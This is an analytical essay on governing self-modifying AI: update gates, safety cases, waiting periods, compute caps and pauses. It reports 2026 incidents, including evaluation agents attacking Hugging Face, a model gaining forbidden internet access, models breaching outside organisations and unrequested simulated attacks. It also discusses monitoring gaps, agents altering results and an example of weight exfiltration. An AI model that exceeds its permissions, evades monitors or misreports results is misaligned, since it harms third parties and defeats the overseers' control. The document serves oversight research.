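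Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. He added 147,456 adjustable numbers and changed only those. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. He estimated L by changing the numbers in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five as a safety margin, which gave 0.168. The formula would have allowed a radius of about 97, but he capped it at 2.53, half the overall size of the starting values. By his calculation, the gate would accept 35.2% of safe changes. All 50 changes he tried inside the radius were safe.

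The test is encouraging about the mechanics but provides little evidence about danger. The guarantee holds only if the estimate of L is high enough, and sampling random directions can make it too low by missing the direction in which behaviour changes fastest. Training does not move weights at random, so it might find that direction. Fifty safe results are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Inside the radius, perplexity changed by at most about 0.05, against a margin of over 16, so none of the changes came near the boundary.

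For an unconditional guarantee, Scrivens needs a proven value of L, not an estimate. He has one for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, about 0.014% of the number in GPT-2. He also derives a formula for language models, but the radius it gives covers only about 3.5 training steps for a model of GPT-2's size and 2.3 for one with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary training takes thousands of steps.

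A developer could verify the version at the edge of the region and draw a new region around it, but each new centre needs its own proof of a margin. Without these proofs, ten steps of 0.019 in the same direction would move the robot's controller 0.19 from the original centre, almost ten times the permitted radius.

Keeping the centre fixed prevents this kind of drift but also limits how far the system can move. Scrivens reports that his gate accepted 5,000 changes in 10,000 steps, compared with about 33 for a statistical gate at a separation of 1, but all 5,000 lie in the same small region. The number of accepted changes is a poor measure of how much the system improves.

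### Limits on what the system can learn to represent

A system that keeps enlarging itself can also lose the ability to detect whether it is improving. The peer-reviewed paper *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when this happens.

Supporters of this view give the example of a system that sorts points on a line into two groups by fitting a polynomial curve, and that raises the curve's degree whenever this improves its score. A curve of degree 1 can only split the line in two, but a curve of degree 9 can sort any ten points into any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss. Each increase in degree improves the system's score, but by degree 9 a perfect score on ten points is no evidence that the system will sort an eleventh correctly.

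The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. For curves of degree d on a line, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the VC dimension of all the versions it could reach, taken together, has a fixed upper limit. Limiting each step separately is not enough, because a system that considers a single rule at each step has a VC dimension of zero at every step but could still reach any rule over an endless run.

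The proposed gate has two conditions. The new version must belong to a family whose flexibility the developer capped before looking at the test data, and its error on that data must fall by a clear margin. Suppose each measured error may be off by one percentage point, and the developer wants every accepted change to reduce the true error by at least two. The measured error must then fall by at least four points, because the old measurement might be one point too high and the new one a point too low. If the true error starts at 30% and the best possible in the family is 10%, the gate can accept at most ten changes before the system stops improving.

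The developer can raise the cap later, but only with more data. The uncertainty in the measured error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of flexibility to the number of test examples, so a family that is four times as flexible needs about four times as many examples for the same precision.

The guarantee assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, which is a poor description of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. It also concerns the worst case. Large neural networks often predict well even though they are flexible enough to memorise their training data, so a system that exceeds the cap loses the guarantee but may still learn well. A low error rate also doesn't show that a system is safe. The theorem is most useful as a warning that a rising score alone can't justify giving a system ever more room to change.

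### What has to stay fixed

Each of these restrictions depends on something the system cannot modify: a proof checker, a time limit, a verified starting point or a cap. Wang and colleagues say that their gate works only if it is protected. A system that can edit the gate may gain by weakening it. A second gate to guard the first would need guarding too, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

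Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues more generally that every modification must leave some structure unchanged. Otherwise nothing makes the result a modified version of the same system rather than a different one. His example is the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which copies a description of itself but does not rewrite the description while building the copy.

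Perrier puts this in the language of operators, rules that turn one state of a system into another. Let U be an update, and let Π pick out the feature that makes the system count as the same one. The feature survives if the order of the two operations makes no difference:

UΠ = ΠU

Suppose we identify a purchasing agent by its $100 spending cap. If an update only reorders the agent's list of suppliers, we can check for the cap before or after the update and get the same result. If the update can rewrite the cap, the order matters. Perrier calls self-modification weak when some such identifying feature survives, and strong when the updates change the distinctions by which anyone could recognise the system. He shows that if a system's picture of itself is built from distinctions that the updates alter, that picture generally changes too. Some part stays fixed in the existing systems he examines,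 including Promptbreeder, which rewrites the prompts that produce and evaluate its later prompts.

Perrier's argument is about identity over time, not safety. A system could keep its serial number through every update and still become dangerous. But the argument affects what anyone can promise about a long series of versions. "This system will always respect its spending cap" means something only if "this system" and "spending cap" still refer to something after the thousandth update. Perrier thinks that superintelligence, as usually defined, requires strong self-modification. If he is right, the definition is a reason not to build such a system, though a weaker one might still be useful enough.

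Engineers have to decide which parts of a self-modifying system to keep unchangeable. Luo and colleagues' central rule for self-improving robots is that no changeable component should both propose a modification and judge it. The same people may run both steps, as long as the steps don't depend on the same changeable component. Luo and colleagues would give the system that writes updates only the permissions it needs for the current experiment, and leave the emergency stop and the authority to approve new versions with a separately controlled service.

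One simulated experiment they describe shows why. A robot agent that explored by itself saved a program for checking whether its attempts had succeeded. The program passed 699 later attempts as successes, but 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the faulty checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The agent had begun to learn from its failures as if they were successes, without any plan to cheat.

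Luo and colleagues also warn against relying on the ability to undo an update. Restoring an earlier version resets only the computer's state and cannot repair a crushed object or a broken gripper. Even the software may not work if the developer restores only one component, since an old controller may be incompatible with a newer memory format. They therefore recommend saving and restoring compatible sets of components, and deciding on trial limits and a way to stop before an update runs.

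### Whether the limits protect enough

The most serious objection is that the proven property may not be the one that matters. Scrivens's test kept a language model's perplexity within bounds, but a model could become much more likely to deceive people with hardly any change in how well it predicts ordinary text. A bound rules out sudden jumps only in the quantity it covers. Nobody has a formula for whether a system pursues what its developers intend, so nobody can calculate a margin or a Lipschitz constant for it.

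Supporters can reply that they don't need such a formula if they limit what the system can do. A fixed check on payments, for example, works whatever the agent's goals are. This is probably the strongest form of the view. It suits harms that pass through a narrow channel, such as payments, commands to a machine or network connections, but is much less useful against harms that look like ordinary output. A filter can check the amount of a payment, but it can't reliably detect whether a persuasive email is honest. The check also has to withstand attack by a system that may become better at finding software flaws than the people who wrote the check.

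Another objection is that the useful modifications may lie outside the limits. This is plainly true of Scrivens's gate for the broadest form of self-modification. If a laboratory trains a successor with a new architecture, the two systems don't have the same list of weights, so there is no distance between them to measure. His results don't cover edits to instructions or code either. A developer could still limit such changes in other ways, such as by allowing edits only in a simple language whose programs always finish, but each restriction needs its own justification.

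Some gates block more improvement than others. In one artificial test that Luo and colleagues report, a very cautious gate accepted none of the proposed updates and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%, but the system learned better when it adopted every update than it did with either gate. Gates have helped in other tests. When an AI agent revised the software around a simulated robot and every revision took effect, performance got worse within a few rounds. When each revision had to outperform the current version before taking effect, success on new tasks rose from 51% to 67%. Checks can therefore improve performance overall when many of the proposed changes are bad. They block the most improvement when nearly all the changes are good, which is also when developers will be most tempted to remove them.

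That temptation is stronger if a rival accepts no such limits and suffers no immediate harm from its unverified changes. The technical case for checkable limits therefore applies only to systems whose developers adopt them, and it gives those developers no way to make others do the same.

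## The view that institutions can decide whether and how fast the change happens

Supporters of the institutional view think companies, regulators and governments can decide whether to apply technical limits of this kind to a given system, and whether a dangerous step happens at all. They reject the last two premises of the argument that better monitoring would not help: that nobody can undo the change, and that somebody will make it. A large training run begins when people approve a budget, reserve chips and start a job, and they can refuse or wait at each point.

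Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a moderate form of the view in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants companies to keep training models but slow the growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on those models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems researchers need to study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

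Others want a halt, some because they think the limit is structural and no amount of monitoring can make a step safe. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement to hold off superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The team concedes that the agreement would give up useful capabilities and the US lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. Inspections might also leak sensitive information. The team still prefers the agreement to a race. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

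Amodei again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

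### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to show that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case for self-modification has to be made earlier, before the system it concerns exists.

OpenAI proposed something close to this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, the operation of the run, and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star"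 and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

Suppose a laboratory wants to continue a run for two more weeks. It might argue that the run will do no serious harm before the next review because the model can't leave its test environment, the monitors would notice an attempt, and staff could stop the run in time. It could test these three claims by hiring attackers to try to break the environment, having staff plant bad behaviour for the monitors to find, and timing shutdown drills. If containment fails in one run in 50, the monitors miss one attempt in 20, and the shutdown fails one time in ten, all three fail together in one run in 10,000, provided the failures are independent.

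A discontinuous change could violate that last condition. A model that suddenly became much better at finding software flaws might use that ability against the environment, the monitors and the shutdown procedure, and the risk could then be one in 50 or worse. A careful reviewer would ask which parts of the argument would still hold if the model were ten times as capable as forecast. The lack of any physical connection to outside networks might still be some evidence of safety, but last month's test results would be much weaker evidence.

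A safety case can show that a run depends on a forecast nobody knows how to make, which gives the developer a reason to refuse the run or make it smaller. Whether the developer then refuses depends partly on who reads the safety case. Mowshowitz worries that an unwilling company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules but reveals little, and he asks who will audit these reports and decide whether they are good enough.

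### Stages and waiting periods

Developers can divide a large step into stages and test the system after each one. Suppose the safety margin is a factor of 8. If capability grows by half in each stage, at least five tests fall inside the margin, because 1.5^5 is about 7.6, which is less than 8. If capability triples in each stage, there may be only one. If each test has a 70% chance of catching the problem, five independent tests would all miss it about 0.2% of the time, while a single test would miss it 30% of the time.

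However, a laboratory can set the length of a stage only in computing power and time. If most of the gain from a month's training comes in a single afternoon, weekly testing does not make the jump smaller. Shorter stages reduce the risk to the extent that capability grows steadily with computing power and time, which those who expect discontinuous change doubt.

Amodei's November essay proposes a "speed limit" under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı* (2026), a Turkish report on the essay, mentions narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei says it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents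 the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on laboratories to keep pace.

A 14-day wait does little at today's speeds. If a successor takes four months to build, the wait adds about 12%. But if automation cut the building time to two days, the same wait would make each round eight times as long. The wait would then set the pace of the whole cycle, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. The table shows the fastest possible feedback under each wait, assuming that building takes no time and that each round doubles capability.

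| Wait | Most rounds in a year | Least time to use up a margin of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 26 | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 6 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 9 months |

A company that takes three months to respond would be safe under either of the longer waits but not under the 14-day one. A minimum wait also rules out infinite growth in finite time, but it does not limit how much one round can add, so a single tenfold step would still exceed the margin.

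How well the rule works also depends on what it covers. It applies only to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so a series of small improvements might never trigger it. Older models can keep working on the successor during the wait. Research on alignment or on the internals of models sometimes makes models more capable too, so the exception for safety work could become broad.

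### Limits on computing power

An outside authority can count chips more easily than it can measure capability. A common rule of thumb gives the computing that a language model's training needs:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip usefully performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish the run in about 17 days, but 100 chips would need nearly five years. If a government knows where the large collections of chips are, it knows who could carry out such a run. It could require permission for runs above a set size and send inspectors to check what the chips are doing.

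Checking how data centres are used is harder than counting them, because the same one can serve customers in the morning and run research agents in the afternoon. Sarma and colleagues find that laboratories don't systematically report how much computing they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of their models' improvement comes from ideas generated by AI. An inspector would need both figures to tell whether self-modification was speeding up.

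Better algorithms also weaken any fixed cap. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after four years a run needs only 1/81 as much computing. The owner of those 100 chips could match the old five-year result in about three weeks. With tenfold gains each year, the highest estimate mentioned earlier, it would take about four hours. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year in the first case and by nine-tenths in the second, and each cut would add more places to inspect.

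Supporters can reply that researchers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a cap would slow the progress that undermines it. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. An agreement could restrict the research itself, but a new algorithm can fit on one page, which makes it far harder to detect than a building full of chips.

A cap on training compute is least effective against self-modification that involves no large training run. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or adds a tool uses hardly any training compute, and adjusting an existing model's weights usually takes much less than training a new one. Limits on all chip use would prevent some of this, since thousands of research agents need a lot of hardware even if none of them trains anything, but they would not prevent a single decisive edit to one file. Compute limits are therefore most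 useful early, when they can determine which models exist to be modified.

### The ability to pause

A pause is useful only if people can start it in time and agree on what would end it. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops some of its research, and the other developers learn of the failure and stop related work. They then analyse the capability, take precautions, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Because competitors stop too, a laboratory loses less by reporting its own bad result.

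Nobody has agreed what would count as a failed test for self-modification. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no accepted signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause.

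*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 1,300 signatories by August. Most of the paper's 23 recommendations aim to give the state the means to act. For example, it recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability appear in a given jurisdiction, and suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules instead of waiting for a treaty.

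Pausing an activity inside a company can take only minutes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the systems it watches. In the earlier timing example, capability that doubles every month grows by only 0.1% in an hour. A company that follows this rule therefore has almost no response delay for anything its monitors notice, but it still has no protection against a single step that exceeds the margin.

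### Weak and strong recursion

Few people in this debate openly argue that AI systems should control the development of their successors. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, argued in November 2026 that people must keep control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and that laws worldwide should enforce this. But he thinks the fear of recursive self-improvement has spread to many ordinary things.

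Ball calls recursion weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. He calls it strong when a technology can plan and develop its successor autonomously. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, because each generation passes on knowledge to its children but doesn't design their brains. He sees METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic as evidence of weak recursion, since people probably specified most of the tasks.

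Ball would not ban weak recursion. Developers already use AI systems to watch other agents, find security flaws and do alignment research, and he thinks AI safety might be impossible without them. A ban would also hold back medicine and the design of new materials. He does support embedded outside evaluators, disclosure of incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits.

Ball's distinction separates cases by who is in control, but people can also lose control because progress is too fast. He expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anything so far. If people approve every successor, but capability passes the safety margin before they understand what they approved, they have authority in name only, which is not enough by Ball's own standard. Amodei's waiting period is a compromise between the two concerns, because it interrupts weak recursion for some weeks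 without forbidding it.

Human authority also depends on what the humans are told. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. A manager might then approve a successor based on results the agent had altered. Partly in response to this kind of problem, the first step of Amodei's September plan was for each company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says the access has fallen short of the promise, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

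### Whether observation failed in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

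Monitoring failed here. OpenAI says that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it started. Perfect monitoring would have shown the first unauthorised action as it happened, so the limit was in the monitoring, and OpenAI's new alert rule is a sensible response.

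Amodei also thinks that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. On that forecast, a nine-day lapse that was survivable in July might not be survivable a year later, because the agents would be much more capable.

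Another case from that summer fits the structural argument better. OpenAI had trained a model to work on tasks for long periods and let some of its staff use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. The evidence from before the change had not shown how the system would behave after it, which matches the second premise. But the deployment was small and reversible, so OpenAI could make up for the poor forecast. It withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures it had seen, and then restored some of the access.

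In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The main failure was in containment, but OpenAI brought the incident under control. It then paused the training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. It fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

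METR and Redwood Research, another outside AI safety organisation, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had uncovered several weaknesses, one of which could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

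Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. The Anadolu Agency reported that the company disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August post, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments. No incident prompted the delay it announced in November. Amodei says that Anthropic wanted more time for safeguards, and that it used the time partly to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

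| What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs of critical hacking ability in a new model | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Breaches during evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Unauthorised internet access in September | 11 days |
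| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks, to January |

These pauses show that a frontier laboratory can stop valuable work at short notice and put the time to use. But all of them were short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes for, and in each case the company that stopped also decided when to start again. Anthropic says it will extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

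Companies can also stop a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. But keeping a model from the public doesn't by itself stop a laboratory from using it to build the next one. Elon Musk made a similar point in September when he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

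In each of these events, people found the problem, sometimes late, and still had time to correct it. The institutional view predicts this, but so does a structural view on which the decisive step hasn't come yet. None of the systems was building its own successor without people, so the events of 2026 have tested institutions only on the easier part of the problem. The institutions did only moderately well, and the first serious attack came to light through its victim.

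### Promises and laws

A company can change its voluntary commitments whenever it changes its mind. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later, the company delayed a training run even though nothing obliged it to.

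The November measures are provisional too. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. They include moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and pausing the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The Bulgarian outlet Actualno noted in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month.

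The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It asks companies for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It might still matter if companies fear the embarrassment of breaking a public promise to the president, though he has said he will never "stifle" AI.

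California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act are binding on OpenAI, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their weak point here is a company's internal use of its models. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its processes for assessing and reducing the risks these laws cover apply to models it has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from systems getting around oversight. Before releasing its most capable model, a laboratory may use it for months to help build the next one.

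Amodei's legislative proposal is meant to close this gap. It would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and let the government or licensed testers block internal training as well as releases. It would also bar companies from training or deploying models above set capability levels without matching gains in safety. In Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules based on capability and says it will support state legislation until Congress acts. As of early December, no federal law contained a waiting period or required permission for a training run.

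The US government can already stop a model without such a law. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A state that can act within weeks has some of the capacity the institutional view requires. But the government acted with few rules and little transparency, so companies can't plan for its orders and outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped the right models.

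### Competition

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer the outcome in which both slow down. Now suppose racing carries a penalty of 2 points. If its rival slows down, a laboratory gets 2 points for racing and 3 for slowing down. If its rival races, it gets −1 for racing and 0 for slowing down. Both therefore slow down without having to trust each other. This is an argument for a law, or an agreement with inspections, rather than a series of promises.

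The numbers also hold only if winning the race is worth something. If both laboratories were sure that the winner would lose control of its system and that everyone would suffer for it, neither would race, even if the other held back. So part of the difficulty is that they disagree about the danger. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compares the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Someone who thinks, like Ball, that most of the feedback so far is an ordinary feature of technology has less reason to slow down.

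Some think no slowdown will happen. "It's literally impossible," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, adding that Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Musk has since endorsed Amodei's call, which shows that such predictions can be too confident, although the endorsement commits him to little. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic came in November, after Amodei's call (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)).

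A leading company can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A lead of a few months leaves room for a six-week delay but not for the one or two years that Amodei wants, which also exceed the usual lead over China. Export controls on chips might widen the lead over China, which is one reason he supports them. But by his figures, one company or even one country probably can't gain enough time alone. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, a condition that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares to extremely complex arms control.

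The first official reactions were discouraging. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes how in September Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and how China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese development and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's support for chip restrictions gives Beijing some reason to read it that way. The restrictions give American laboratories time to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China to slow down with them.

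The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help each government learn sooner about a failure in the other's laboratories, but it doesn't limit what either side may train.

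## How abrupt progress has been and whether jumps can be foreseen

Waiting periods, staged training runs and incident hotlines work better if capability grows in small steps, or if people can foresee large ones. Past progress offers evidence on both points, but nearly all of that evidence comes from systems that people designed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored close to zero if they had fewer than about 13 billion weights, and scores rose sharply at that size.

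Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for getting some digits right, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

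Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the probability a model gave to the right answer often rose while its accuracy was still near zero. But they pointed out that this didn't let anyone predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. Once a jump has happened, researchers can look for a measure that improved smoothly, which is easier than knowing in advance which measure to watch.

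Later work suggests that some jumps don't come from the scoring. For *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. On some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that learned the task and one that mostly didn't. The chance of landing in the first group rose smoothly with model size, although any single model either had the ability or lacked it.

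A laboratory usually trains its largest model only once. If the chance that a model learns a particular skill rises from 20% to 40%, the laboratory might forecast the 40% correctly and still not know whether its model will have the skill until training ends.

### A task with twenty steps

Suppose an agent needs twenty steps to copy its own weights to an outside server, and an error at any step ruins the attempt. If the steps are independent and it succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

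| Success at each step | Success at all twenty |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As in the ten-step example, the overall score jumps while the underlying ability rises smoothly, so staff who had recorded success on individual steps could have foreseen the jump. But their forecast would need to be precise. If they expected the next version to succeed at 97% of the steps in a 20-step task, give or take two percentage points, their forecast for completing the whole task would range from 36% to 82%.

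The smooth column may not be the one that matters for safety. If a failed attempt alerts the staff, the danger depends on the probability that the agent succeeds on its first try, and that probability does jump. If the agent can fail repeatedly without consequence, the danger arrives earlier. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

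In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that language models make more errors when their earlier errors are still in the text they are working from. Because steps are not independent, a model's success rate on single steps can overstate how well it will do on a long task.

Self-modification adds a possibility that the table leaves out. Suppose the agent succeeds at 80% of steps, then writes a small tool that detects each failure and retries the step once. Both tries fail only 4% of the time, so the agent now succeeds at 96% of steps, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 44%. The weights haven't changed, so anyone forecasting from the model's score on single steps would miss the jump. They would have to test the agent together with its new tool.

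### Recent trends

The broadest measure of progress is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which estimates both how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent pace at about 14 points a year. Astra's 17-point gain over GPT-5 took about 13 months, which is close to that trend.

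The index began rising faster in 2024. To check whether this was just noise, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that keeps accelerating, to each of four capability metrics and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the metrics showed strong acceleration because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method therefore made the index rise faster without causing one enormous jump.

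An average over many benchmarks can hide a jump in one of them. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. These scores are comparable, and the rise took less than six months.

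On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which had features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The difference of 37 percentage points came from the software around the model. An agent that can rewrite its own software might make a similar gain without any training, like the agent that writes itself a retry tool. An initial score of 0.5% also gave little indication of how close models were to doing well, because a test that almost every system fails can't separate those that nearly passed from those that were far from passing.

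Results in cybersecurity matter more for safety. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that recent results were above the earlier trend. In September, the institute reported on a simulation in which agents could attack targets they had no permission to touch, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This more than fourfold increase may reflect a greater ability to attack, a greater tendency to try, or both.

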